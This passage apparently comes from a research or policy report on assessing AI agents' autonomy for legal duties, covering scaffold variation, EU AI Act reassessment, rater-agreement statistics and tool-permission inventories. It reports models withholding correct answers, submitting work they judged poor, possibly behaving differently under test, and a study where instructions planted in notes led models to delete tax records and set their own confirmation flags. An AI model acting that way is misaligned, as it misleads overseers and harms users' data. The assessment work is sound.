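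These results don't necessarily conflict. METR compared scaffolds that professionals had developed and checked for faults, while a public leaderboard collects whatever people submit, including early attempts. A well-made scaffold may add little to a strong model, but a poor scaffold can still hold the model back. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found a consistent difference between specialised and general scaffolds over 21,730 agent runs. The specialised scaffold won 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce scientific results, and 11 of 12 on a set of SWE-bench tasks.

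Agents with the same success rate may still behave differently. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the tasks. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the amount of text a model processed per solved task varied up to fortyfold between scaffolds. The kinds of failure also differed, with one scaffold prone to idle loops.

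METR saw behaviour closer to agenticness when it read the transcripts. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do something for a user who wasn't there, such as save its changes to the project's history. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once kept to a four-step plan until the last step, when it identified its solution as poor but submitted it anyway. An assessor of autonomy or goal persistence would want to record both behaviours. A time horizon doesn't measure either, so finding that scaffolds don't affect success gives little assurance that they don't affect agenticness.

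Evidence on prompts is thinner. Kapoor and colleagues noticed that one benchmark includes an instruction not to guess, and that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld answers even when they had found the right information. The benchmark counted these as failures. One line in a prompt changed whether the agent went ahead or held back, which matters more to an assessor of agenticness than how the answers were scored. They also found a scaffold whose instructions on how to abstain contradicted the benchmark's, and some models lost marks for following the scaffold's. A deployer who adds a cautious sentence to a vendor's prompt could create a similar conflict without noticing.

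Assessors also need to record how much reasoning the model is allowed to do before it answers. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. Assessors therefore can't assume that the highest setting gives the highest score.

Silent updates are the hardest changes to study because the assessor may not know about them. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name and address. They also found that OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, could by default serve versions compressed to different degrees under one name. They reported both as obstacles to running a leaderboard and did not test how much each change affected scores.

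The SWE-bench leaderboard shows roughly how much a system's score can change while its name stays the same. One team made three entries under the same scaffold and model names, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* attributes the differences to changes in the scaffold between submissions. Across the five pairs of scaffold and model with repeat entries, the median gap was 5.4 points. An assessor who ran the payment agent once in March and once in June could see a gap of that size and not know whether the agent had changed or the test was noisy. The assessor could measure the noise alone by running the agent several times on the same day.

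### Why more testing doesn't replace a fixed configuration

An assessor might hope to average all this variation away by running more tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* shows when that works, using 22 benchmarks. It treats reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the thing one wants to compare. For a ranking of models, a simplified form of its calculation is:

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *S*/*s* + *T*/*t* + *R*/(*s* × *t*))

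Here *M* is the variation due to lasting differences between models. *S* is the variation that arises because models differ in which scaffolds suit them, *T* is the equivalent for tasks, and *R* is everything left over. The test uses *s* scaffolds and *t* tasks. Adding tasks shrinks the terms containing *T* and *R* towards zero, but *S*/*s* shrinks only if the test uses more scaffolds.

In practice this ceiling is low. On nine of the benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, where 1 is perfect, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. On one web-browsing benchmark, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, had a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 on the same data, because they treat differences between scaffolds as part of what is being measured.

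This is a strong argument for scoring a fixed configuration whenever the law allows it, but it doesn't show that scores are reliable enough for legal thresholds. The high figures are for rankings, which can stay the same while every score drifts. A legal trigger at a certain score needs the score to be stable, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found scores substantially less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which fixing the configuration doesn't prevent.

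### Recording the configuration and deciding when to reassess

An assessor of the payment agent would start by fixing the exact version of the scaffold and a dated release of the model, since the provider can switch a general model name to a newer release. If the provider offers no dated release, the assessor can record the date and rerun a small, fixed set of invoices every few weeks to see whether the results change.

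The configuration also includes the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, the approval rules, the events that start the agent, its memory, its reasoning setting and its budget. A budget that is too small can make an agent look less persistent than it is. METR worried that 8 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) had been too few for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so it repeated the test with 32 million. The result barely changed, but METR needed the second test to find that out.

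The assessor should also read some of the logs before accepting a result. Kapoor and colleagues paid for a large set of runs before discovering that one scaffold's prompt contained examples from the test, and they had to discard the results. METR's scoring program marked some correct answers wrong because they contained extra spaces.

The assessor would then test the agent at its default settings and at the most autonomous setting available, and report both results. Suppose the vendor's default requires a signature for each transfer, but a menu option releases payments automatically. The product would be at L4 by default and at L5 with that option on. If a legal duty began at L5, the law would have to specify which result counts, and an average would describe neither setting. If the duty fell on the firm, the assessor would also test the configuration the firm runs.

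Some later changes make the score out of date. For the payment agent, a reasonable list would be:

| Change | What the assessor repeats |
|---|---|
| Someone removes the approval step or raises the amount below which it doesn't apply | The autonomy level, from the settings |
| The agent gains a tool, or write access where it could only read | Directness of impact, then the behavioural tests with the new access |
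| A new trigger lets the agent start without a person | The autonomy level, from the settings |
| The vendor replaces the model version or the scaffold | The behavioural tests |
| Someone rewrites the agent's goal, or the rule on when it should ask | Underspecification and the behavioural tests |
| Someone changes the reasoning setting or the budget | A short, fixed set of tasks, with full tests if the results move by more than the usual noise |

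Several of these checks take minutes because the answer is in the settings. Testing a system after its model is replaced takes much more work, and vendors replace models often. Requiring full tests after every minor release would either delay security fixes or lead people to ignore the rule, so the short set of tasks could serve as a first check after a model replacement too.

The EU AI Act has its own reassessment rule, which applies only to high-risk systems. Under Article 43, a system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a "substantial modification", even if the same deployer continues to use it. According to Recital 128, the rule covers changes that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and changes to the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, the resulting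 changes are exempt as long as the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

The Act's test would only sometimes agree with the table. A new scaffold is plausibly a new software architecture. If a hiring tool starts sending rejections without a recruiter's approval, that probably affects the human oversight the Act requires, so it could be a substantial modification. If the firm removes the signature from its payment agent, the agent moves from L4 to L5, but it probably isn't high-risk, so the Act's rule wouldn't apply.

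*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes harder cases. In one, a personnel department lowers the cut-off for its shortlist through the vendor's own settings screen, which changes no code or training data but may change the risk. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one and the system's accuracy shifts. Whether such changes count as substantial modifications depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, and Schnurr notes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. A customer that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system may itself take on the provider's duties.

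Schnurr also doubts that the Act's rule on changes of purpose suits a general-purpose system that gains tools and planning. Such a system might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it, and there is usually no earlier conformity assessment to compare it with. A dated record of the system's tools, approval rules and test results would provide part of the missing baseline. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which Schnurr says the EU's AI Office was still developing in June 2026.

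One of Schnurr's examples suggests an addition to the table. A hospital's risk-scoring system receives a routine update, and a separate system that warns of deteriorating patients becomes less accurate, even though it hasn't been changed, because it sets its alarm thresholds from those risk scores. The payment agent would be affected in the same way if it relied on a separate program to flag suspicious invoices and that program began to miss more of them. The record should name the systems whose outputs the agent uses, so that an update to any of them prompts at least the short set of tasks.

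The Act's exemption for changes determined in advance is worth copying. A vendor could declare a range of settings, such as approval limits between zero and €10,000 and a fixed list of tools, and have the assessor test both ends. The firm could then change settings within that range and would only have to log each change. This would work only if no setting in between were more agentic than the ends. That is a fairly safe assumption for a single approval limit, but when several settings interact, as in Claude Code's sandbox mode, the assessor would have to test some combinations.

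## Scoring with rubrics and checking that assessors agree

Two assessors can score the same dated record of the payment agent's settings, prompt and logs differently. One might rate a clerk an approver because the clerk signed every batch of transfers, while the other might rate the clerk an observer because the clerk signed forty batches in two minutes. A rubric is a written guide to what evidence earns which score, meant to settle such cases in advance.

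A usable rubric names an attribute, defines its levels and specifies the evidence to check. "High, medium or low autonomy" names an attribute and its levels but doesn't define the levels or specify any evidence. A better rule for the clerk would reserve L4 for agents whose user can see the payee and the amount and can refuse the transfer. It would list the approval settings and a sample of approval times as evidence. It would also cover cases where the settings show an approval step but the approval times suggest that users approve transfers without reading them. Without a rule for such cases, the two assessors could choose different levels and both say they had followed the rubric.

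### A rubric for reading code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric that an assessor can apply by reading the scaffold's code, without running the agent. This is cheaper than a behavioural test and can't cause an accident. The rubric has five attributes with three levels each and is for applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework in which several agents can converse, use tools and consult a person.

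| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | What the assessor checks in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | The agent can run any code | Whether the developer switched off code execution |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | A container protects the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine | Container and browser settings |
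| Orchestration | The agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible, but with a limit | No limit | The maximum number of rounds or automatic replies |
| Human in the loop | The agents always consult the user | They consult the user about when to stop | They never consult the user | The human-input setting |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs | Logging and display functions |

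Some of these checks are close to looking up a fact. AutoGen's human-input setting has three values (always, terminate and never), which correspond to the three levels. On the flag for actions, an application scores "higher" unless its developer explicitly turned code execution off.

Other cases need judgement. An application can have one agent that talks to the user and several sub-agents that consult nobody, so an assessor who searches the code for human involvement will find it even though the sub-agents have none. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They suspect the answer depends on the kind of action the person is approving. The relevant safeguard may also be outside the code. If the firm's bank required a second signature on its own website, the payment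 agent's code would show no human in the loop, and an assessor using the rubric would score the agent too high.

The rubric measures only part of agenticness. It scores what the paper calls decision autonomy, the ability to implement decisions without human oversight. It omits how specific the agent's goals are because that can't be determined from the code.

### Agreement beyond chance

To find out whether a rubric works, several people have to score the same systems independently. The share of scores that match is a poor measure of their success. Two assessors who call nearly everything "high" will match most of the time even if neither has looked at the evidence. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two assessors, corrects for this:

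kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two assessors would match if each gave out scores at random but kept their own proportions of each score. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two assessors score the autonomy of two groups of ten agents as "high" or "middle". In each group, they disagree about two agents, and each assessor gives the higher score to one of the two.

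| | Lopsided group | Balanced group |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "high" | 7 | 4 |
| Both say "middle" | 1 | 4 |
| They split | 2 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.375 | 0.60 |

In the lopsided group, each assessor says "high" eight times out of ten. By chance they would both say "high" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "middle" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. In the balanced group, each assessor uses each score five times, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60.

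Statisticians call this the prevalence problem. The lower kappa is still informative, because when one assessor in the lopsided group says "middle", the other agrees only half the time, compared with 80% of the time in the balanced group. If a duty applied only to "high" agents, a "middle" score would release a company from it, and in the lopsided group those are the scores most in doubt.

Real data can show an even wider gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged whether the points made in peer reviews were correct. On 568 points from human reviewers, pairs of experts agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to prevalence, was 0.81 for the same judgements. The customary labels for these values are "slight" agreement for kappa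 and "almost perfect" agreement for AC1. In *ragR* (2026), two annotators disagreed about only one statement out of thirty, but kappa was exactly 0 because one of them had given every statement the same rating.

In a lawsuit, each side could therefore hire an expert who truthfully reports a favourable coefficient. Switching to AC1 wouldn't prevent this, because AC1 has its own bias. It is higher for the lopsided group of agents above (about 0.71) than for the other group (about 0.60). A court would learn more from the full table of each assessor's scores.

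Many studies of ordered scales use Krippendorff's alpha instead. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the ratings were paired at random. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Its ordinal version gives larger disagreements more weight, so a disagreement between L1 and L5 lowers alpha more than one between L4 and L5. For unordered categories, Caban recommends Cohen's kappa with two fixed raters and Fleiss' kappa with three or more. For ordered scales with three or more raters, Caban recommends alpha.

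By convention, researchers draw tentative conclusions when alpha is above 0.667 and strong ones when it is above 0.80, according to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026). Kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly labelled "moderate", and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These cut-offs are only customs, and they don't reflect the consequences of imposing a duty on the wrong company. The two groups of agents also fall under different labels, although the assessors disagreed equally often with both.

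### Three researchers and ten applications

Cihon and colleagues tested their rubric on ten AutoGen applications. They chose five because many developers had starred them on GitHub and five because they were significant for other reasons, such as AutoGen Studio, a platform for building agents. Three researchers scored each application and then settled on consensus scores. Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 across all the scores, but it varied a good deal between attributes:

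| Attribute | Consensus scores (lower / middle / higher) | Fleiss' kappa | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 | 84% |
| Environment | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Observability | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Actions | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 | 78% |

The last column is an estimate calculated from kappa, assuming that the three researchers' individual scores had about the same spread as the consensus scores.

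The overall figure of 0.64 counts as "substantial" agreement, but it is higher than three of the five individual figures, and the average of all five is 0.54. Pooling the scores probably raised it. Two people who had never opened the code but knew that most applications score "higher" on actions would match on that score about 68% of the time. The fifty consensus scores are spread much more evenly (10 lower, 15 middle and 25 higher), which cuts chance agreement to about 38%. The pooled kappa therefore counts some matches as better than chance when they come only from knowing that AutoGen applications tend to score high on actions and low on observability. Knowing this doesn't help anyone tell two applications apart. A company that disputes its score for actions would be right to reject 0.64 as evidence that the score is reliable.

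The kappa of 0.30 for actions is also less worrying than it looks. By the estimate above, the researchers gave matching scores on actions almost as often as on orchestration, and most of the difference in kappa comes from the many "higher" scores. The sample is also small, since three researchers scoring ten applications give only thirty pairs of scores per attribute. If one researcher had departed from the other two on one more application, two of those pairs would have stopped matching and kappa would have fallen to roughly 0.1, while a single change toward agreement could have raised it to roughly 0.5.

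But a statistical artefact doesn't fully explain the disagreement over actions. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can write their own tools or add other frameworks, which a search for AutoGen's settings won't find. One researcher might score an application "middle" because its code execution flag is off, while another might notice a home-made tool that runs commands anyway and score it "higher". A written rule about home-made tools might resolve that dispute, but testing a hundred applications would only make kappa more precise.

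Observability may be the weaker attribute in practice, since its estimated raw agreement is the lowest of the five. The researchers found it hard to separate logs that help a developer from information that lets a user see what the agent is doing. The scale is also easy to misread, because a well-monitored system scores "lower". The paper's discussion states that no application got a lower score on observability, but its table shows five with that score and none at the top of the scale. Environment was difficult to score for a similar reason to actions, because an agent inside a container can sometimes reach further than it seems to by calling other systems.

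### The same release with different evidence

Assessors can also disagree because they have seen different evidence. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Its scale grades one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes for engineering maturity, meaning how well the agent's developers have built in mechanisms such as step limits, approval of risky actions and protection of passwords. It doesn't measure agenticness, and a very autonomous agent with good safeguards could earn a high grade. The paper rules out using a grade as evidence of legal compliance. But the procedure resembles what an assessor of agenticness would do: collect evidence, rate many attributes from 0 to 3, and convert the ratings into one grade by fixed rules.

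The researchers rated 30 public code repositories on 40 such capabilities. The raters were language models, nearly all of them the same version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and no human took part. For each repository, three raters received an evidence file of at most 90,000 characters, with no more than 6,000 from the introductory README. A rater was supposed to abstain if the answer might be in a file it had not received.

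When a fresh panel judged the same evidence files, it gave 27 of the 30 repositories the same level as the earlier panel (kappa 0.79, 95% interval 0.52 to 1.00). In another comparison, of 22 repositories, most of the evidence files had changed between panels because the researchers had revised the software that assembled them. Only 11 levels matched (kappa 0.09, 95% interval −0.24 to 0.42). The samples are small, but the intervals don't overlap. The panel changed in both comparisons, so a new panel alone is unlikely to explain the lower agreement in the second. In a further check on eight repositories, all eight levels matched when new judges scored the same files, although the researchers hadn't picked those repositories at random.

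This barely showed in the agreement on individual ratings. Alpha was 0.887 with the same files and 0.812 with the changed ones, both above the strictest customary cut-off. It stayed high because abstentions were treated as missing data, so only ratings that both panels gave were compared. Some capabilities are gates, so a failing score on one limits the whole level. If a panel can't rate a gate, the level is uncertain and the headline result is the lower possibility. Agreement about whether a gate could be rated fell from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.29 when the files changed. Naik and colleagues traced every unrated gate in the main panel to material that was in the release but missing from the evidence file, such as the code that sets the step limit.

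Assessors of the payment agent could have the same problem. Suppose only one of two teams receives the firm's contract with the bank, which contains the transfer limits. The teams might agree on every attribute they both scored and still put the agent at different levels. An agreement statistic for legal use therefore has to count "could not assess" as an answer.

*AgentStripes* also shows how to tell a harmless low coefficient from a serious one. Alpha was only 0.50 for whether someone else can run the agent from its instructions, but 74 of 80 ratings were the same and none fell below the passing score, so the low figure was another effect of prevalence. The alpha of 0.22 for whether the agent reports its failures was more serious, because agreement on which releases fell short was also low, at 0.25 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. For whether an agent's generated code runs in isolation,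 agreement on which releases fell short was 0.88. A regulator would want this measure because the decision that a release falls short has consequences.

The 0.79 may overstate how closely human assessors would agree on the same files. Judges from one model family probably read the files in similar ways, so they could agree more often than assessors from competing firms would, and they could also make the same mistakes.

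### How closely people agree about autonomy

Human experts have agreed less well on scales closer to autonomy. In the Stanford study *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated 844 tasks from real occupations, with at least two experts per task. They rated how far current AI could automate each task and how much human involvement it would need, from H1 (the agent handles everything alone) to H5 (the agent can't function without continuous human involvement). Alpha was 0.539 for automation and 0.511 for human involvement. Both are below the cut-off for even tentative conclusions, although the researchers obtained extra reviews to keep each task's ratings reasonably close.

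The experts had no particular agent to assess, though. When they rated a credit analyst's review of financial statements, they had to imagine how well an agent of early 2025 would do it. Part of their disagreement was probably about what agents could do at the time rather than what H2 and H3 meant.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) removed most of that guesswork in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They recorded 20 professionals using a coding agent to build a model predicting which employees were likely to leave a company. Two of the researchers then used the transcripts, screen recordings and prompts to rate how much each person had delegated, again from H1 to H5. The two raters chose the same level for only half of the sessions but were never more than one level apart. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.65.

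If a legal duty began at the boundary between two levels, assessors who disagreed by one level across that boundary would also disagree about whether the duty applied. Weighted kappa counts one-level disagreements less than larger ones, so it understates their legal importance.

The same two researchers agreed more closely on narrower questions. When they classified the strategy each person used in four phases, such as planning and reviewing, they agreed on 91% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.84. The people and the recordings were the same, so the broad level seems to have been harder to judge. Ma and colleagues also found that people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed during the task. An assessor who wants to know whether the firm's clerk checks payments should therefore look at the logs as well as ask the clerk.

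Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran a much larger test. Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, had 361 people recruited online make 1,831 classifications of AI systems, including a missile defence system and a credit scorer, from short descriptions. A classification counted as consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level. With the best of the three simpler frameworks, people were consistent about impact for five of eight systems and about autonomy for only two. (Impact here means how serious the consequences could be, not how directly the system acts.)

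These participants were members of the public working from descriptions about a paragraph long, and professionals with access to the system should do better. But the participants had less trouble classifying impact from the same descriptions, so the short descriptions can't fully explain the trouble with autonomy.

Agreement can be very high when the question is narrow and the evidence is fixed. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), two researchers read 67 sets of written answers from software developers and coded how much autonomy each developer would accept from AI, with a weighted kappa of 0.94. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives raters lists of pass/fail criteria, and three human raters reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.996. Neither study asked people to score a system's autonomy, but the results suggest that assessors should, wherever possible, replace "How autonomous is this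 agent?" with questions such as "Can it send money before a person sees the amount?"

Assessors can disagree even when they share a rubric and see the same evidence. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) gave three annotators the same rubric and the same 56 agent actions, and asked when someone should step in. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Kappa for the three pairs of annotators was 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18. Kappa is sensitive to prevalence, and few actions were flagged, but this sensitivity doesn't easily explain the lack of a unanimous flag. A rule for L3 that depended on whether an agent asks for help "when appropriate" would require much the same judgement.

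Neither the 37 discrepancies in the 2025 AI Agent Index nor the single-rater scores of *The Autonomous Agency Scale* provide a usable figure for agreement between assessors. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) used a panel to score vendors from 1 to 10, but the individual scores weren't kept, so nobody can calculate how closely its members agreed.

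### Improving agreement

Attaching examples to each level would improve the rubric. For the payment agent, it could describe one approval step that earns L4 and another, with forty signatures in two minutes, that doesn't. Aiken found that people classified systems more consistently and accurately with a summary rubric to consult. They also classified autonomy better when its levels were named "action", "decision" and "perception" rather than high, medium and low. The framework with those names also had shorter definitions, which may explain some of the improvement. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched or logged 78 employees of a large company as they classified AI systems under the EU AI Act, and concluded that clear explanations and practical examples helped. The study focused on what support people needed rather than on their accuracy.

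Examples help when assessors interpret the same words differently. They help less when a system resembles none of the examples, and a badly chosen example can lead assessors to agree on the wrong score.

Giving every assessor the same evidence file deals with the problem that *AgentStripes* exposed, but it gives whoever compiles the file a lot of power. A vendor could include the approval settings and leave out the log that shows how quickly the clerk approves. Two panels might agree perfectly because both lacked that log. To test for this, a regulator could have two teams compile their own files for a sample of systems, score them separately and compare the final levels. Agreement would probably be lower than with a shared file, but the test would be closer to what happens when a company hires its own expert to challenge a score.

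It is less clear whether training the raters improves agreement. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training attended a session on the relevant articles of the AI Act. Three of them then judged each excerpt of technical documentation for compliance. Alpha was 0.651, which the paper calls too low for strong conclusions. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have raised agreement considerably without bringing it up to the cut-off.

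The rules that raters have to apply cause part of the difficulty. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) had four raters sort 87 requirements of the AI Act into three classes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69. They agreed most on duties to produce documents and least on requirements where they had to use their knowledge of AI to identify a risk. Training can teach assessors to apply a rule, such as one about home-made tools, only after someone has written it.

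Adjudication, in which raters discuss their differences or a third person decides, gives a regulator the single score it needs and can catch plain mistakes, such as an overlooked setting. But the final score doesn't show how much the raters disagreed or whether a different panel would reach the same result. It is better to measure agreement before adjudication, as *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) did in a study of agents that operate phones. Two experts labelled the agents' outputs without seeing each other's judgements or knowing which model had produced each output. The researchers calculated agreement from those labels before a third expert settled the uncertain cases.

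*Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, distinguishes how well the annotators agree with each other from how well each agrees with the final reference score. The person who sets the reference score first sees both annotators' scores and reasons, so it will tend to resemble their scores. If an assessor reported only agreement with the reference score, the rubric would look more reliable than it is.

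The choice of test systems can also distort the agreement figures. A sample of spell-checkers and fully unattended trading programs would produce a high kappa because the two are easy to tell apart. For a duty that begins at L5, most of the sample should be agents that plausibly belong at L4 or L5, such as payment agents overseen by hurried clerks. The report should give the agreement for each attribute separately, every assessor's original scores, and the number of systems that two independent panels placed on opposite sides of the threshold.

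## Using tool and permission inventories to score directness of impact

An assessor doesn't need to run the payment agent to find out whether it can send money before a person sees the amount. That depends on the bank access the firm has given the agent and on the rule for when a transfer needs a signature, and anyone with access to the settings can look up both. A *permission inventory* lists the access rights and approval rule for every tool the agent can use.

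An agent changes the world through its tools, so a list of those tools is a natural proxy for directness of impact. People also agree fairly well about what tools do. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets agents find and call tools run by others. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that act on something outside the agent. Fourteen people labelled 100 tools each and matched the model 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. This is higher than most agreement on broad autonomy levels, although the question is simpler and one of the raters was a model.

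Stein's three classes are too coarse to base a legal duty on, because saving a draft and wiring a million euros both count as acting. An inventory therefore needs to record more about each tool than its class.

### Compiling the inventory

For the payment agent, an inventory might look like this:

| Tool | Access | What it can reach | Can the action be undone? | Whose credentials | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
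| Invoice inbox | Read | Every message in the accounts mailbox, including messages from strangers | Nothing to undo | The department's mailbox login | None |
| Purchase-order lookup | Read | All orders and supplier records | Nothing to undo | A shared service account that can also edit supplier records | None |
| Bank transfer | Write | Any bank account, up to €50,000 a day | Only if the recipient returns the money | The firm's bank login | None |

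The assessor should take the list of tools from the running scaffold, which has to describe each tool to the model before the model can call it. The access rights come from the bank's and the database's settings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a developer can restrict, among other things, which tools the agent sees, which recipients and amounts it can enter, how much data comes back and what a sub-agent may do. The assessor has to record such limits, because a transfer tool that can pay only existing suppliers, and no more than €500 at a time, can do much less than the one in the table.

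Whether an action can be undone is harder to decide. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) argue that actions can't be placed on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. In one of their examples, an agent cancels a trip but can't get a refund for the flight. In another, it withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it. A "yes" or "no" in the column would hide these differences. The assessor should record who can undo the action, how long they have to do so, and what effects would remain.

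*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how reliably assessors can fill in these columns. In the study, two language models labelled 366 MCP tools based on their code. Their labels for whether a tool was destructive matched for 89% of the tools (kappa 0.70), where "destructive" covered irreversible deletion, sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands. Their labels for the kind of confirmation the code required matched for 95% (kappa 0.93). Two people checked a sample and felt sure about whether 56 of the tools were destructive. They disagreed with the models on five of these, all of which the models had labelled destructive and the people thought reversible or harmless.

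The approval column needs checking in two places, because under MCP either the *server* or the *host* can ask a person to confirm a tool call. The server offers the tools. The host is the application the user works in, and it runs the model and forwards its calls. Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 repositories from the official MCP registry and estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% interval 82 to 95%). Of 41 open-source hosts and development kits, 32 have no approval step by default. When the researchers paired the sampled destructive tools with the 25 hosts that are finished applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval. Developers on each side often leave confirmation to the other. The makers of one mapping server skip their own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

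An assessor also has to record whether a person or the model confirms an action, because some tools require only a confirmation flag that the model can set itself. Yao and colleagues planted an instruction in a list of notes telling the model to delete tax records, and four of five low-cost models carried it out in 479 of 960 runs. When the planted text didn't mention the flag, models still set it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts. An inventory entry of "confirmation required" would be accurate for such a tool, even though no person confirms the action.

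### Turning the inventory into a score

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for financial institutions that keep a register of their agents. It gives each tool a weight: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading from an outside source, 2.5 for a write that can be reversed and 5 for one that can't. The tool score *T* is the sum of the weights, capped at 20. The overall risk score is

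*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

Here *I* is the potential harm from a wrong output, scored from 1 (the agent only retrieves information) to 10 (it writes directly to a trading or credit system without anyone confirming the action). *A* is autonomy, scored from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, the riskiest, and those that score at least 15.2 but below 28.5 are in Tier 2.

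The weighted sum is a poor measure of directness of impact. Twelve read-only tools that query outside sources score 12, while a single unrestricted command line scores 5, even though an agent could use the command line to delete files, send data out and query the same twelve sources. The cap makes no difference because neither total reaches it.

The sum also depends on how a developer packages functions. If the developer merged the twelve lookups into one tool with twelve options, the score would fall from 12 to 1 even though the agent could do as much as before. Packaging varies a lot in practice. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), the median server offered 8 tools and the largest offered 300.

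Narayanan and Nagaraj know that many harmless tools can add up to a high score. One of their 17 example agents is a document indexer with 60 internal read-only tools. Its raw tool score of 30 is capped at 20, and it scores only 2 for impact and 1 for autonomy, so its overall score is a sensible 9.2, well inside Tier 3. But its tool score is still the highest of the 17, ahead of the 13 for the agent that executes trades. A regulator who used the tool score alone to measure directness of impact would rank the indexer first.

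The payment agent has a tool score of 6 (0.5 + 0.5 + 5). If an assessor gives it 8 for impact and 5 for autonomy, its overall score is 26.4, which is Tier 2. If another assessor gives it 9 for impact, its overall score rises to 29.4, which is Tier 1. A one-point disagreement about impact therefore changes the overall score by 3 points, more than the 2.4 points that come from the tools, which an inspector can check. The scales also overlap, since the description of the highest impact score already includes write access and the absence of human confirmation.

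Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, because tools add at most 8 points and Tier 2 starts at 15.2. But this argument holds only for agents that score low on everything else. If the firm connected the payment agent, at 26.4, to eleven more internal read-only databases, the agent would reach 28.6 and enter Tier 1 without gaining any new way to change anything outside itself. The framework has so far been run only on simulated agents, so nobody knows whether independent assessors would assign the same scores.

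An assessor could instead score an agent by its most powerful tool. The agent with the command line would then score 5 and the agent with twelve lookups 1, which is the right order. Extra databases or different packaging would not change either score. However, an agent that can only make bank transfers would score the same as one that can also edit personnel files and email every customer. The score would also depend on classifying one tool correctly. If two assessors disagreed about whether a bank transfer is reversible, one would give the payment agent 2.5 and the other 5.

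A better summary would give the most serious kind of action the agent can take without approval, followed by the number of separate systems it can change. Some legal duties wouldn't require a summary. If a duty applied to any agent that can make irreversible payments without approval, the bank-transfer row alone would show whether it applied.

### Tools that can do almost anything

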